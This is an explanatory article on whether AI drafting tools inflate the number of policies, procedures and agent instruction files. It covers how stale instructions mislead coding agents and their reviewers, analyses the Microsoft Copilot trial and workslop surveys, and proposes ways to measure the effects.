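# AI drafting and documentation sprawl: effects on organizations and on the oversight of AI agents

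## Governing documents, documentation debt and why cheap drafting is suspected

An organization has documentation sprawl when it holds more documents than their owners can keep correct and consistent. Writing a policy, specification or procedure used to take hours or days, which limited how many an organization had. AI tools can now draft one in minutes, but somebody still has to notice when it stops being true. Staff have always worked around outdated documents. AI agents now work under those documents too, often with nobody watching each step.

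Suppose a company's payments team has no agreed procedure for releasing new versions of its software. The manager asks an AI model to write a deployment policy and has eight polished pages a minute later. The policy names the script that tests a release, the command that undoes a bad one and the people who must approve database changes. The manager reads it, finds nothing wrong and saves it where the team's coding agent will load it whenever it starts work. Three months later, the team moves to new servers, which need a different undo command. The engineers learn the new routine from one another, and nobody opens the policy. Three months after that, the agent releases a faulty version, follows the policy and runs the old command, which acts on servers that no longer handle payments. A reviewer who compares the agent's log with the policy finds that they match.

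### How instructions reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as editing code or changing a live system. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents as taking a goal in ordinary language, breaking it into tasks, and writing or running code with little human intervention. For example, someone on the payment team types "release the new version", and the agent issues commands until the release is out. A governing document is a policy, specification, procedure or instruction file that sets out how people or agents should act. The term covers the eight-page policy but not a brochure for the payment service.

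An agent can work only from what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The user's request, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands all share that space. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh window. Anything the agent worked out in an earlier session is lost unless it was saved to a file.

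Coding agents usually get these instructions from an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that they load at the start of every session. The website for the open AGENTS.md format describes the file as a "README for agents", after the introductory file written for programmers, and lists deployment steps as suitable content. The files vary a good deal in length. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues contrast a 21-line file in a bioinformatics project, which covers commands, code style and folders, with a file in another project that has 329 lines and 74 sections.

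When a session starts, Claude Code collects the instruction files in the starting folder and every folder above it and joins them into one text, from the broadest to the most specific. If a file contains an import line naming another document, the program pastes that document in too, which is one way the eight-page policy could enter. Anthropic's help page *Give Claude context* explains that the model receives the full text as a user message directly after the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the product). The program does not reread the files at every turn, so a correction made mid-session normally takes effect in the next session. OpenAI's Codex works in much the same way. *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a program that gathers at most one file per folder, from the top of the project down, before the agent does any work, and stops adding files at a combined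 32 KiB (roughly 32,000 characters) unless the user raises the limit.

No step in this sequence checks whether the text is accurate. The program can detect that a file exists and measure its length, but it can't detect whether the undo command in the file still works. Loading an instruction also doesn't enforce it. Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. To stop an action regardless of what the model decides, a team needs an automatic check, a program that runs on every change and blocks or reports violations of a rule.

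A skill is a written procedure that an agent loads only when a task calls for it. According to Agent Skills, the format's documentation site, the agent sees each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task fits the description, and may open further files or run scripts while following them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it has to fill in a form. The payment team's old undo command is in an instruction file, so it enters the context window in every session. If the team had stored its policy as a skill, the command would have stayed out of the window until somebody asked for a release.

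Oversight is people's ability to know what an agent was told to do, see what it did, judge the difference and correct it. The payment team's reviewer could see what the agent had done but misjudged it because the document they checked it against was out of date. An agent that had found and used the new command would also have been misjudged, because it would have appeared to break policy.

Instruction files and skills originated in software development, and most of the controlled evidence on how agents use documents comes from that field. Any claim that the findings also hold for a bank's or hospital's procedures is an inference.

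### Documentation debt, sprawl and their neighbors

Software engineers treat what happened to the eight pages as a kind of debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in the early 1990s, comparing shipping a first version of code to borrowing, which is useful as long as the team repays soon by rewriting the code. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) defines the principal as the cost of fixing the known faults and the interest as the continuing cost of leaving them in place.

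Documentation debt is the future burden of missing or outdated documentation. The interest is the extra work for each person or agent who uses the documentation until somebody fixes it. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) uses the term broadly, for any problem in a project's documentation, including documents that nobody ever wrote. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) concentrates on a narrower problem, text that still refers to code the developers have removed. The broad use complicates the argument against easy drafting, because it counts the payment team's missing policy as debt. Asking an AI to write the policy repaid that debt but also created eight pages that could become outdated.

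*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) describes a case from pyflow, an open-source tool for analyzing programs. Its AGENTS.md lists a command that runs the tests in a certain folder. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but two later edits to the file left the line unchanged. In terms of documentation debt, the principal is the one-line edit needed to correct the command. The interest is the extra work for any agent that runs the command, finds no tests and has to look for them. That work recurs whenever a later task reaches the line, so the interest can grow with the number of sessions while the principal stays the same.

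Such a line is a stale instruction, meaning it was once correct but stayed in the document after the facts changed. The payment team's old undo command is another. A command mistyped on the first day is wrong but not stale. The distinction matters in practice because a careful review before approval can catch a typing error but not a change that hasn't happened yet.

Whether a team has documentation sprawl depends on how its total number of documents compares with its upkeep capacity, which is the number it can review and correct on schedule with the hours it has. According to the AGENTS.md website, OpenAI's main repository, the shared store of a project's code, held 88 AGENTS.md files at the time of writing. Those files would not be sprawl if they had enough attentive owners, but two people with no time to reread their ten procedures may have a serious sprawl problem.

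Sprawl differs from poor quality, which can affect a single document. A policy may be vague, padded or mistaken from the day it appears, or it may be workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the substance to whoever receives it. One competent rewrite fixes a bad document but does little for sprawl, which can consist entirely of documents that were excellent when they were written.

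Red tape is a different problem from documentation sprawl. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration* (2022) traces most empirical work on red tape to a 1993 definition by the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman, who described it as rules that remain in force and impose a compliance burden but do not serve their intended purpose. Bozeman separated "rules born bad", which never had a legitimate purpose, from "good rules gone bad", which had one and lost it, and insisted that formal rules are not in themselves a fault. If the payment team had to collect three signatures before correcting a spelling mistake on its website, and the signatures prevented nothing, the rule would be red tape even if it were accurately written down and reviewed every quarter. Some stale instructions are good rules gone bad, but many are not rules in this sense, such as a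 wrong folder name, which imposes no duty on anyone. Red tape can be fixed by repealing the rules, whereas a sprawling collection of documents may contain many rules worth having that the organization has too little time to maintain.

### The suspected chain

The case against easier drafting depends on four claims, each of which could be false independently of the others: drafting takes less effort, organizations keep more or longer documents as a result, upkeep does not increase to match, and outdated text then misleads agents and the people who oversee them.

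| Claim | Observation that would confirm it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting gets cheaper | Total hours per approved document fall, counting the time people spend checking and correcting the draft | Checking and correcting use up the hours that the AI saved |
| Organizations keep more or longer documents | The stock in force grows faster after the tools arrive than before, and faster than in similar teams without them | The stock stays level because teams discard drafts, replace old documents or spend the saved time on other work |
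| Upkeep does not grow to match | Reviews fall overdue, and more documents go unchecked after a change in the facts they describe | Owners review the larger stock on schedule and correct or delete what has changed |
| Stale text misleads agents and overseers | On the same task, agents make more mistakes or do more needless work with the stale text than with a corrected one; reviewers approve wrong actions because they match the text | Agents check the text against the live system and lose nothing by it; reviewers spot the mismatch |

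First drafts have clearly become quick to produce. According to Anthropic's help page, generating an instruction file from a project's code and reviewing it takes about five minutes. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and, according to a staff member, had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule with AI. The department's general counsel said a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes (Ascher, 2026). But the relevant measure is all the work required until somebody with authority approves the text. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), an evaluation of generative AI in companies, makes a suitable comparison, giving estimated hours for individual bank procedures by hand and with AI.

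It is less obvious whether easier drafting leads to a larger stock of documents. Tao of Mac's *AI as a weapon of mass cognitive destruction* (2026), a post on a personal blog, states the suspicion as many office workers would, saying that documents that once filled a page now fill six because writing no longer takes any effort. This is one person's complaint, and it is partly about documents such as meeting agendas. A bloated agenda wastes an hour but needs no upkeep afterwards, whereas a policy stays in force until somebody withdraws it.

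Economists call the more general idea the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons. Using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption, because new uses become worthwhile. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, applies this to automated evaluation, with conditions that also apply to drafting. Consumption rises only where people wanted more than they could obtain, and where the remaining expense and effort do not outweigh the saving. A team that already has every policy it wants will save some time but write nothing extra.

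The claim about upkeep depends on one person saving time while another does the extra work. Bozeman and Youtie's *Robotic Bureaucracy* described an earlier version of this in universities, where software sends researchers automatic emails about grant reporting and compliance, shifting the burden from administrators to researchers. Hill takes the general point from Cao and colleagues, who use the term "discernment gap" for what happens when plausible material becomes abundant while the capacity to evaluate it stays scarce. Still, some documents need less upkeep than others. A naming convention may hold for ten years and a server address for only ten weeks, so the number of documents can double without doubling the work. A team can estimate whether it can keep up by comparing the hours of upkeep its documents need with the hours it has.

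Real incidents tend to surface when someone acts on outdated information. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer at Amazon had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Such incidents are weaker evidence against AI drafting than they seem, because outdated pages misled people long before AI wrote any, and one neglected page can mislead someone even in an organization with very few documents. To blame AI drafting, an investigator would have to show that it produced a surplus of documents and that the surplus is why nobody corrected the page.

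### The rival hypothesis

AI may also make it easier to review, correct and delete documents, so an organization's documentation could improve even as it grows. Claude Code already has a command that searches a team's instruction files and skills for references to missing files or commands, advice written for older models, and files that contradict each other. It lists its findings with proposed edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. A search like this after the payment team's move might have flagged the old undo command if the script behind it had disappeared. If the script still existed but pointed at the wrong servers, the mismatch would be harder to find.

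Governments are trying the same thing on a larger scale. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool, built by Stanford researchers, that searches 500 million words of US state law for reporting requirements, commissions and fees. The project found a provision still in New York law that requires reports on action against "subversive" teachers, a measure the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1967. In July 2026, the state's governor drew on this work in ordering agencies to remove outdated requirements. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a tool at the US Treasury that can both identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

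The disagreement depends on which part of upkeep takes the most work. Hill distinguishes evaluation, which measures a thing against a criterion, from judgment about which considerations matter and from authorization, the decision to commit the organization, and argues that their costs need not fall together. Finding a reference to a folder that no longer exists is evaluation, and software does it easily. Deciding whether the payment team still needs two people to approve a database change takes someone who knows why the rule exists and has the authority to drop it. If most upkeep is evaluation, the rival hypothesis is stronger, but if most of it is judgment and authorization, AI will produce long lists of doubtful passages for the same few people to rule on. Hill adds that automated evaluations can share evidence and errors, so a model that audits a policy it drafted may miss its own mistake.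 In New York the tool turns statutes into datasets, but agency staff still have to review the mandated reports and decide which to reform.

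## Testing whether AI drafting makes an organization produce more documents

The best evidence on whether AI tools lead people to produce more documents is a randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The trial suggests a small increase at most. It ran from September 2023 to October 2024, so it tested early versions of the tool. It also counted all Word documents together, without separating policies from meeting notes, so an organization that wants to know whether AI is adding to its governing documents will have to count them itself.

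Faster drafting doesn't show that an organization produces more documents. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets software developers do, one participant reported drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finishing it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. The participant could spend the eight working days saved on four more documents of that length or on something else. Another participant could do the same work without AI, only more slowly, which suggests that AI gave them the same output in less time.

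### The Copilot trial

When Copilot was new, Microsoft let each firm buy only a small number of licenses, and Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used this limit to run an experiment, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*. Each of 56 very large firms, most of them multinationals, chose a pool of suitable workers and allocated licenses among them at random. Over 6,000 workers took part, each with a 50% chance of a license. Most firms kept to the allocation for six months. Because licenses were assigned at random, any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be luck should be due to the license.

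The researchers measured activity through telemetry, the usage records that Office programs send to Microsoft. They could see when someone started, opened or edited a file, but not what was in it. They counted whoever made the first edit to a document as its creator, and whoever made the most edits as its primary editor. They compared how each group's weekly activity changed from the months before the licenses arrived to the months after.

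Workers without Copilot created 0.44 Word documents a week on average, or about 23 a year. License holders created 0.02 more a week, an increase of 4.6%. That is roughly one extra document per person per year, which sounds negligible until a company with 10,000 license holders adds it up to 10,000 documents. Among workers who actually used Copilot, the increase was 11.2%. (The paper's table gives the users' increase as 0.495 documents a week, which would have more than doubled their output. The percentage in the text implies a misplaced decimal point, with 0.0495 as the intended figure.)

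License holders also read 6% more Word documents that their colleagues were still writing, and users read 14% more. Dillon and colleagues interpret this as people giving more feedback. If so, people spent some of the drafting time that AI saved them on reviewing colleagues' drafts.

The figures of 4.6% and 11.2% come from the same experiment. The 4.6% figure is an intention-to-treat estimate, the average effect of receiving a Copilot license whether or not the worker used it. The 11.2% figure estimates the effect on workers who did use Copilot. In an average week, only 38% of license holders used it, and the average at individual firms ranged from 9% to 75%.

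A simplified example shows how the second figure follows from the first. Suppose 100 workers receive licenses, 40 of them use Copilot, and the 100 together create two more documents a week than they would have without the licenses. That is 0.02 extra documents a week per license. If an unused license changes nothing, the 40 users created all the extra documents, at 0.05 each. Comparing users with non-users would be simpler but misleading, because people who write a lot have more reason to use a writing tool and would have produced more documents anyway.

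The lower figure is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to buy licenses for a whole department, since some staff won't use the tool. Dillon and colleagues expect the long-run effect to fall between the two figures, because more people will learn to use Copilot but the new users may gain less from it than the early enthusiasts did.

The Decoder's *AI boosts workplace productivity but effects vary by role* reports that, in early results from what appears to be the same Microsoft trial, Copilot users created and edited 10% more documents, with increases of 25 to 30% at some organizations. The closest figures in the January 2025 analysis are much lower, with license holders editing 1.6% more Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and users editing 3.9% more. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop 3 Key Insights from Real-World Research on AI Usage* also publicizes results from individual customers, including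 a financial services company where employees with Copilot co-edited 33% more documents than those without. When a vendor has dozens of firms to choose from, a few will show large increases by chance, so these cases are poor guides to what a typical firm should expect.

### Why the later analysis found no change

Four months after the first analysis, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) extended it to 66 firms and 7,137 workers in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They reported no change in the number of documents that workers completed as primary editor. In a November 2025 revision, they still could not detect any shift in the quantity or composition of workers' tasks when individuals received the tool.

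The two results look contradictory, but the numbers underneath them are close.

| | First analysis (January 2025) | Later analysis (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers behind the Word figures | All participants, including those who rarely used Word | 2,525 regular Word users |
| What the researchers counted | Documents created | Documents completed as primary editor |
| Usual number per worker per week | 0.44 | 0.76 |
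| Estimated effect of a license | 4.6% more | About 4% more |
| Range compatible with the data | 1% to 8% more | 2% fewer to 10% more |

The ranges in the last row are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the papers' standard errors. The later range includes zero, which is why the researchers report no change, but it also includes the whole of the earlier range. The result is therefore consistent with a small increase as well as with none, and it does not prove that Copilot had no effect on the number of documents.

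Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Creating a document takes one edit, and the person who makes that edit may never do most of the writing. The first analysis also found no statistically significant change in the number of completed documents, so the two papers agree on that measure. The researchers treated a document as complete once it had received 90% of all the edits it would ever get. They chose this cutoff because it often coincided with signs of completion, such as someone attaching the file to an email. By that rule, an abandoned draft also counts as complete. Neither measure shows whether anybody approved a document or put it into force.

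The samples also differ. More than half the participants hardly used Word, and the later analysis left them out of its Word results. The average is more meaningful without thousands of people who had nothing to draft, but the smaller sample makes a small effect harder to estimate.

The later paper also applied a stricter statistical test. Workers at the same firm share deadlines, training and managers, so their results tend to move together and provide less information than results from the same number of unrelated workers. Dillon and colleagues therefore grouped the errors by firm. They also corrected for the number of outcomes tested, since anyone who checks dozens of measures will find a few apparent effects by luck. After both corrections, the increase in one document count remained statistically significant. License holders completed about 9% more documents with several contributors,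 though from a low base of one every seven weeks.

The evidence that Copilot sped up writing is also weaker than it first appears. In the first analysis, license holders finished their documents 6% sooner on average, but Dillon and colleagues attribute this mainly to an increase in quickly finished documents, with no fall in the number that took over a week. If a worker writes the same long report as before and adds two short memos, the average completion time drops even though the report took just as long. Part of the apparent gain in speed may therefore come from an increase in small documents.

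Both results are hard to apply today, mainly because most participants' colleagues had no access to Copilot. For the median worker, only 11.9% of close coworkers had it, which usually meant one person. A worker can get through email faster without asking anyone, but producing more shared documents often requires colleagues to agree on who writes what. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference in effects for workers with more licensed coworkers. But even in that group, only 37% of coworkers had access on average, so the trial provides little evidence about workplaces where everybody does.

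Such workplaces are now common. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports over 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026 and describes newer products that carry out a whole task and return a finished result. The trial's participants had a tool that drafted text when prompted. Wider access and stronger tools could increase the number of documents, but they could also reduce it by letting staff answer questions directly from company records instead of asking for a memo. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

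The effect of AI drafting on governing documents depends largely on who can put one into force. A company-wide policy on database access needs approval from several people, so a faster first draft may change little. In the payment team's case, the manager needed nobody's agreement to save eight pages where the coding agent would load them. If AI drafting does increase the number of governing documents, the growth will probably appear first in team procedures and instruction files, which one person can add alone.

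### Evidence from outside randomized trials

ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring how employees use their computers, reports a much larger change. It compared 10,584 users' activity in the 180 days before they adopted AI tools and the 180 days after, and found that their time on email rose by 104%. But in the later analysis of the Copilot trial, license holders' email time fell by 1.3 hours a week, from a starting point of 11.7.

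A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the increase, because people don't adopt tools on random dates. Suppose an analyst becomes a team leader in March, starts to receive twice as much email and turns to an AI assistant to cope. The analyst's email time doubles after adoption, but the promotion caused both the increase and the adoption. Holidays can also distort the comparison. For someone who adopts a tool in January, the previous 180 days include the summer and December holidays, when there is less email to read.

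Comparing adopters with non-adopting colleagues over the same dates would remove the effect of the holidays but not of the promotion. Random allocation removes both, since people about to be promoted are equally likely to be in either group. ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in findings that make managers want to monitor workloads. Microsoft has an interest in Copilot's success, and its employees wrote most of both trial papers, but a vendor has less room to choose a favorable comparison when the tool is assigned at random.

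In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, describe an eight-month study of a firm of about 200 people, where they observed work expanding as employees used AI. Researchers on site can find out why somebody took on an extra task, which telemetry can't reveal. Their account suggests a way documents could multiply that the Copilot trial might have missed. For instance, a designer who starts building small programs may also start writing specifications for them.

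However, it is an inference that more work led to more documents. The study covers one firm and has no comparison group, so a new product or a demanding client could account for some of the expansion. It gives an organization a reason to look for growth in its documents and some idea of where to look, but it doesn't estimate how much growth to expect.

### Policies, procedures and regulations

None of these studies counts policies, specifications or procedures separately. The Copilot researchers could not have, because they never saw what was in the files. A 5% increase in all Word documents could consist entirely of meeting notes that nobody needs to maintain, or it could include a doubling of procedures, which make up a small part of most people's writing.

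Figures on how people use AI don't show whether AI drafting makes an organization produce more documents. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Copilot's chat assistant, found that writing and editing account for more than 20% of the activities people use it for. A worker who asks for six revisions of one paragraph adds to that share without producing another document.

Some companies are starting to inventory their procedures. Microsoft describes an AI agent at the clothing company Levi Strauss that went through 1,100 of the finance department's standard operating procedures and catalogued 18,000 tasks in a day. This count covers only one moment, so to detect growth Levi's would need to repeat it with the same definition of a procedure. To attribute the growth to AI, it would also need to compare these results with those from departments that write without AI. Still, taking the inventory,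 which would once have kept several people busy for weeks, is no longer a serious obstacle to measurement.

Regulation is the field where officials have been most open about wanting AI to draft binding text. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation plans to do this, but the plan shows only what the department intends. Staff had reportedly drafted an aviation rule with AI, but a single draft can't show that the department is producing more rules than it would have otherwise.

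Measuring that would require a yearly count of the rules the department proposes, finalizes and repeals, compared with its own earlier counts and with those of agencies that draft without AI. Proposed and final rules need separate counts because US agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing a final rule. A tool that shortens drafting from months to minutes may therefore only increase the number of proposals waiting to be finalized.

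A rise in the number of published rules would also be ambiguous, because a rule can exist solely to repeal earlier ones. An agency that publishes 50 repeals in a year has drafted a lot but ends the year with fewer obligations to maintain. A new administration may also issue or withdraw rules for political reasons unrelated to drafting tools. Within a company, the number of documents written can likewise differ from the number in force.

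### A test for one organization

An organization can copy the main strength of the Copilot trial by giving teams access to a drafting tool at different times, in random order. Suppose the payment team belongs to a company with 24 teams, each of which keeps its own procedures. The company draws lots to decide which twelve teams get the tool in April and which twelve get it in October. From April to September, the teams still waiting show what would have happened to the others without the tool.

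The draw should assign access by team, because colleagues share documents. If half the payment team had the tool, the other half would soon be working with AI-drafted procedures too. Assigning by team also gives everyone on an early team access at the same time, which few of the Copilot participants experienced.

Each month, the company records three numbers for every team:

- **Documents created:** governing documents that came into force that month. Drafts don't count until someone with authority approves them or, for an instruction file, until an agent starts to load it.
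- **Documents retired:** those that somebody withdrew, deleted or merged into another document.
- **Documents opened:** how many different documents at least one person other than the author opened. The company should log agents separately, because they load instruction files automatically.

These counts should start six months before the first teams get access and, where possible, come directly from the document system or version history, because teams that have to report their own totals may clean up their files first. The company also has to decide in advance what counts as one document. Otherwise, a team that splits a long policy into five files will appear to have written four new documents. Recording the total number of words as well guards against this error and shows when documents get longer but their number stays the same.

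The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Each is a monthly average for a group of twelve teams, with "before" covering October to March and "after" covering April to September.

| Invented monthly figures | Early teams before | Early teams after | Late teams before | Late teams after | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 40 | 58 | 38 | 44 | 12 |
| Retired | 30 | 34 | 29 | 31 | 2 |
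| Net growth | 10 | 24 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Opened | 300 | 306 | 290 | 294 | 2 |

The last column is a difference-in-differences calculation, the same basic method that the Copilot researchers used. It takes the change in the early teams and subtracts the change in the late teams over the same period. For documents created:

(58 − 40) − (44 − 38) = 18 − 6 = 12

The early teams wrote 18 more documents a month after getting the tool. The late teams also wrote six more a month without it, perhaps because an audit was approaching and every team had procedures to write. Subtracting those six leaves 12 that can be credited to the tool, provided that the audit would have affected both groups equally. Drawing lots makes this a reasonable assumption, and the company can check it by seeing whether the two groups' output rose and fell together during the six months before April.

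Retirements in the early teams also rose, by two a month more than in the late teams, so the tool adds a net ten documents a month to the stock. By the end of September, the early teams hold about 60 more governing documents than they would have without it. If retirements had risen by 12 a month, the tool would have sped up turnover without changing the number of documents.

In this example, people open only two more documents a month, although dozens more are available. Either most of the new documents go unread in a typical month or people are reading them in place of older ones. Documents that usually go unread can still be useful, since a procedure for a data breach is needed only when a breach happens. But the small increase in reading means that staff are unlikely to notice errors in the new documents just by using them.

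A difference of 12 documents could still be due to chance, because there will always be some teams that write more in one half of the year than the other. Suppose the changes in individual teams have a standard deviation of one document a month (again an invented figure). With twelve teams in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.41 documents per team. The estimated effect is one document per team per month, with a 95% range of roughly 0.15 to 1.85, or about 2 to 22 extra documents a month across the twelve early teams.

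So the company can be fairly confident that the tool increased the number of documents, but not of the size of the increase. It also could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the Copilot trial, because a 5% increase on 40 documents is two a month across twelve teams, well within the noise. If the estimate had been zero, the company could have ruled out only increases above about 25%. A company with fewer teams, or with teams that vary more, would learn even less.

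The late teams get the tool in October, which provides a second test. If the tool caused the first increase, their output should then rise relative to the early teams'. The monthly figures also show whether the increase lasts. A team that has put off writing its procedures for years may produce a dozen in April and then return to its usual rate. A rate that stays high for a year is more worrying, since every month adds to the number of documents that somebody has to keep correct.

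The company should also record how many teams use the tool. If only eight of the twelve early teams used it, the 12 extra documents a month would be one per team with access but 1.5 per team that used it, by the same reasoning as in the Copilot trial. Late teams may also be drafting with AI tools they found themselves, which would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small.

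Many organizations have already given everyone an AI assistant and can't sensibly take it away from half their staff. They can instead stagger the rollout of a narrower feature, such as a skill that drafts procedures in the company's format or an agent that writes a specification from a meeting transcript. This would measure the effect of that feature on top of the general assistant. If even this is impractical, a company may be able to reconstruct several years of monthly document counts from the version history of a shared document store. It can then compare teams that adopted AI early with teams that adopted it late. This is weaker evidence than choosing the early teams at random, since the teams that adopted early may have had the most to write, but it still shows whether the stock of documents is growing and which teams are adding to it.

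## Measuring what AI-drafted documents cost the people who read them

AI drafting saves the author time but doesn't make the document faster to read. If the draft is longer or vaguer than what the author would have written by hand, every reader spends extra time on it, and the total grows with the number of readers. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists "asymmetric effort" among the typical features of AI slop, meaning that a simple prompt yields something that would have taken real work without AI.

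Suppose a manager has to tell 40 colleagues how to give contractors access to customer data. Writing two clear pages by hand takes three hours, and each colleague reads them in five minutes. With an AI tool, the manager produces eight pages in 20 minutes. Each colleague then spends 15 minutes reading them, and a quarter spend another 12 minutes finding out what some passage means, which adds an average of three minutes per reader.

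| Invented example, in minutes | Written by hand | AI draft sent as it is | AI draft cut to two pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 180 | 20 | 60 |
| Each reader, on average | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| All 40 readers | 200 | 720 | 200 |
| Total | 380 | 740 | 260 |

Sending the AI draft unedited saves the manager 160 minutes but adds 13 minutes of reading for each recipient. The added reading time cancels the saving at 160 ÷ 13, or about 12 readers. The long draft therefore still saves time overall in a team of eight, but with 40 readers it nearly doubles the total time spent. The manager is unlikely to notice, because each of the 40 readers loses too little time to report it.

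The last column shows that AI drafting need not have this effect. If the manager spends another 40 minutes cutting the draft to two pages, the total falls well below the handwritten version's. An organization therefore needs to know how often people send the long draft and how much time their readers lose.

### The workslop survey and its $9 million

The best-known estimate comes from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received and that they spent 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. BetterUp estimates the loss at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people.

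The annual figure is easy to rebuild. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share of affected workers as 41%, which would be 4,100 people in a company of that size:

4,100 × $186 × 12 = $9.15 million

With the rounded 40%, the result is $8.93 million. The calculation assumes that the $186 applies only to affected employees. Another BetterUp page, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, gives $186 as the monthly cost "per employee", which would bring the total to $22.3 million.

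The $186 estimate combines the time lost with respondents' salaries. If each affected worker dealt with one incident a month, $186 for 1 hour and 56 minutes would mean pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. Few desk workers earn that much, so the estimate must be based on more than one incident a month. In April 2026, The Guardian published figures from the same survey that fit better. It reported losses of 3.4 hours a month and $8.1 million a year, which implies about 1.8 incidents a month and pay of roughly $50 an hour.

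However, 1.8 incidents a month is hard to reconcile with the 15.4% figure. If both figures describe the same workers, they receive fewer than 12 pieces of work a month, or about one every two working days. That is possible if respondents counted only substantial reports. If they also counted emails and chat messages, that total is too low to be right, and at least one of the two estimates is far off.

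A bigger problem is what the two hours are compared with. Dealing with a colleague's work takes time whoever or whatever wrote it. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, that the nearly two hours were "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI". Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the cost dramatically:

$9.15 million × 20 ÷ 116 = $1.58 million

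That works out at about $32 a month per affected worker. It also leaves out whatever the sender gained. If AI saved the sender half an hour on a document with one recipient, the company gained ten minutes overall, even though the recipient lost 20. The 20 minutes is itself a rough estimate, since nobody can time how long they would have spent on a document that doesn't exist. Still, roughly $1.6 million is a better starting point for estimating what AI has added to a company's costs, while $9 million is closer to the total cost of handling the bad documents.

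The survey, which was taken only once, also has no baseline from before AI, so it can't show whether the total amount of bad work has grown or whether AI now produces what tired colleagues used to write themselves. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* points out that employees were producing poor memos and slide decks long before AI tools, and that workers in professional services, a field known for overwrought slides, were among those who reported the most workslop.

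Recipients also had to guess which documents came from AI. They may count a memo with little substance as workslop because it sounds like a chatbot, even if a colleague wrote it without AI, and they may not notice when a good memo was written with AI's help. Senders' own reports also give only a rough estimate of how common workslop is. BetterUp says 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time, whereas Axios reports that 18% of those who use AI at work admitted to sending AI content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". The figures presumably differ because the surveys asked different questions.

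BetterUp has a commercial reason to find a large problem. Its summary of the results ends by recommending its own coaching platform, and The Guardian describes Jeffrey Hancock, who led the Stanford side, as a scientific adviser to the company. The survey still shows that a large minority of desk workers believe they receive such documents, and their accounts are specific. One project manager, quoted in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity* (MacLellan, 2025), redid a supervisor's poor AI-generated work because asking the supervisor to redo it felt too awkward. But the dollar figure has since lost its original qualifications. By June 2026, *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) was giving $9 million a year as the cost of rework for companies that went all-in on AI.

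A second survey, Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), covered 2,078 US workers in April 2026. According to Miami Herald's *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds*, 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work from coworkers who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of employees without managerial duties and 63% of vice presidents and top executives. Checking other people's work is part of a manager's job, so managers would probably have reported more rework in any year. Even so, managers and executives approve policies and procedures, and an hour of their time costs more than the hour a junior colleague saved.

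### Logging readers' time

Hospitals can measure some of this without relying on anyone's memory, because electronic health records log how long clinicians spend on each task. If a clinic gives a randomly chosen half of its physicians a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, the logs can show separately how long each group spends reading and replying.

Reading time and reply time both matter, because a physician using the tool reads a draft as well as the patient's message. If the draft adds five seconds of reading per message, a physician who answers 50 messages a day spends about four more minutes a day reading. The tool saves that physician time only if it cuts the daily time spent replying by more than that.

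The clinic's logs would not cover the time patients spend reading. If the drafts made replies 20% longer, patients who read at a steady pace would spend 20% longer on them. A worried patient may well prefer the fuller explanation, but few readers of an expenses procedure would.

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. If physicians spend less time writing notes as a result, a hospital would also have to log the length of the notes and the time the next clinician spends reading them to learn whether the work disappeared or moved to somebody else.

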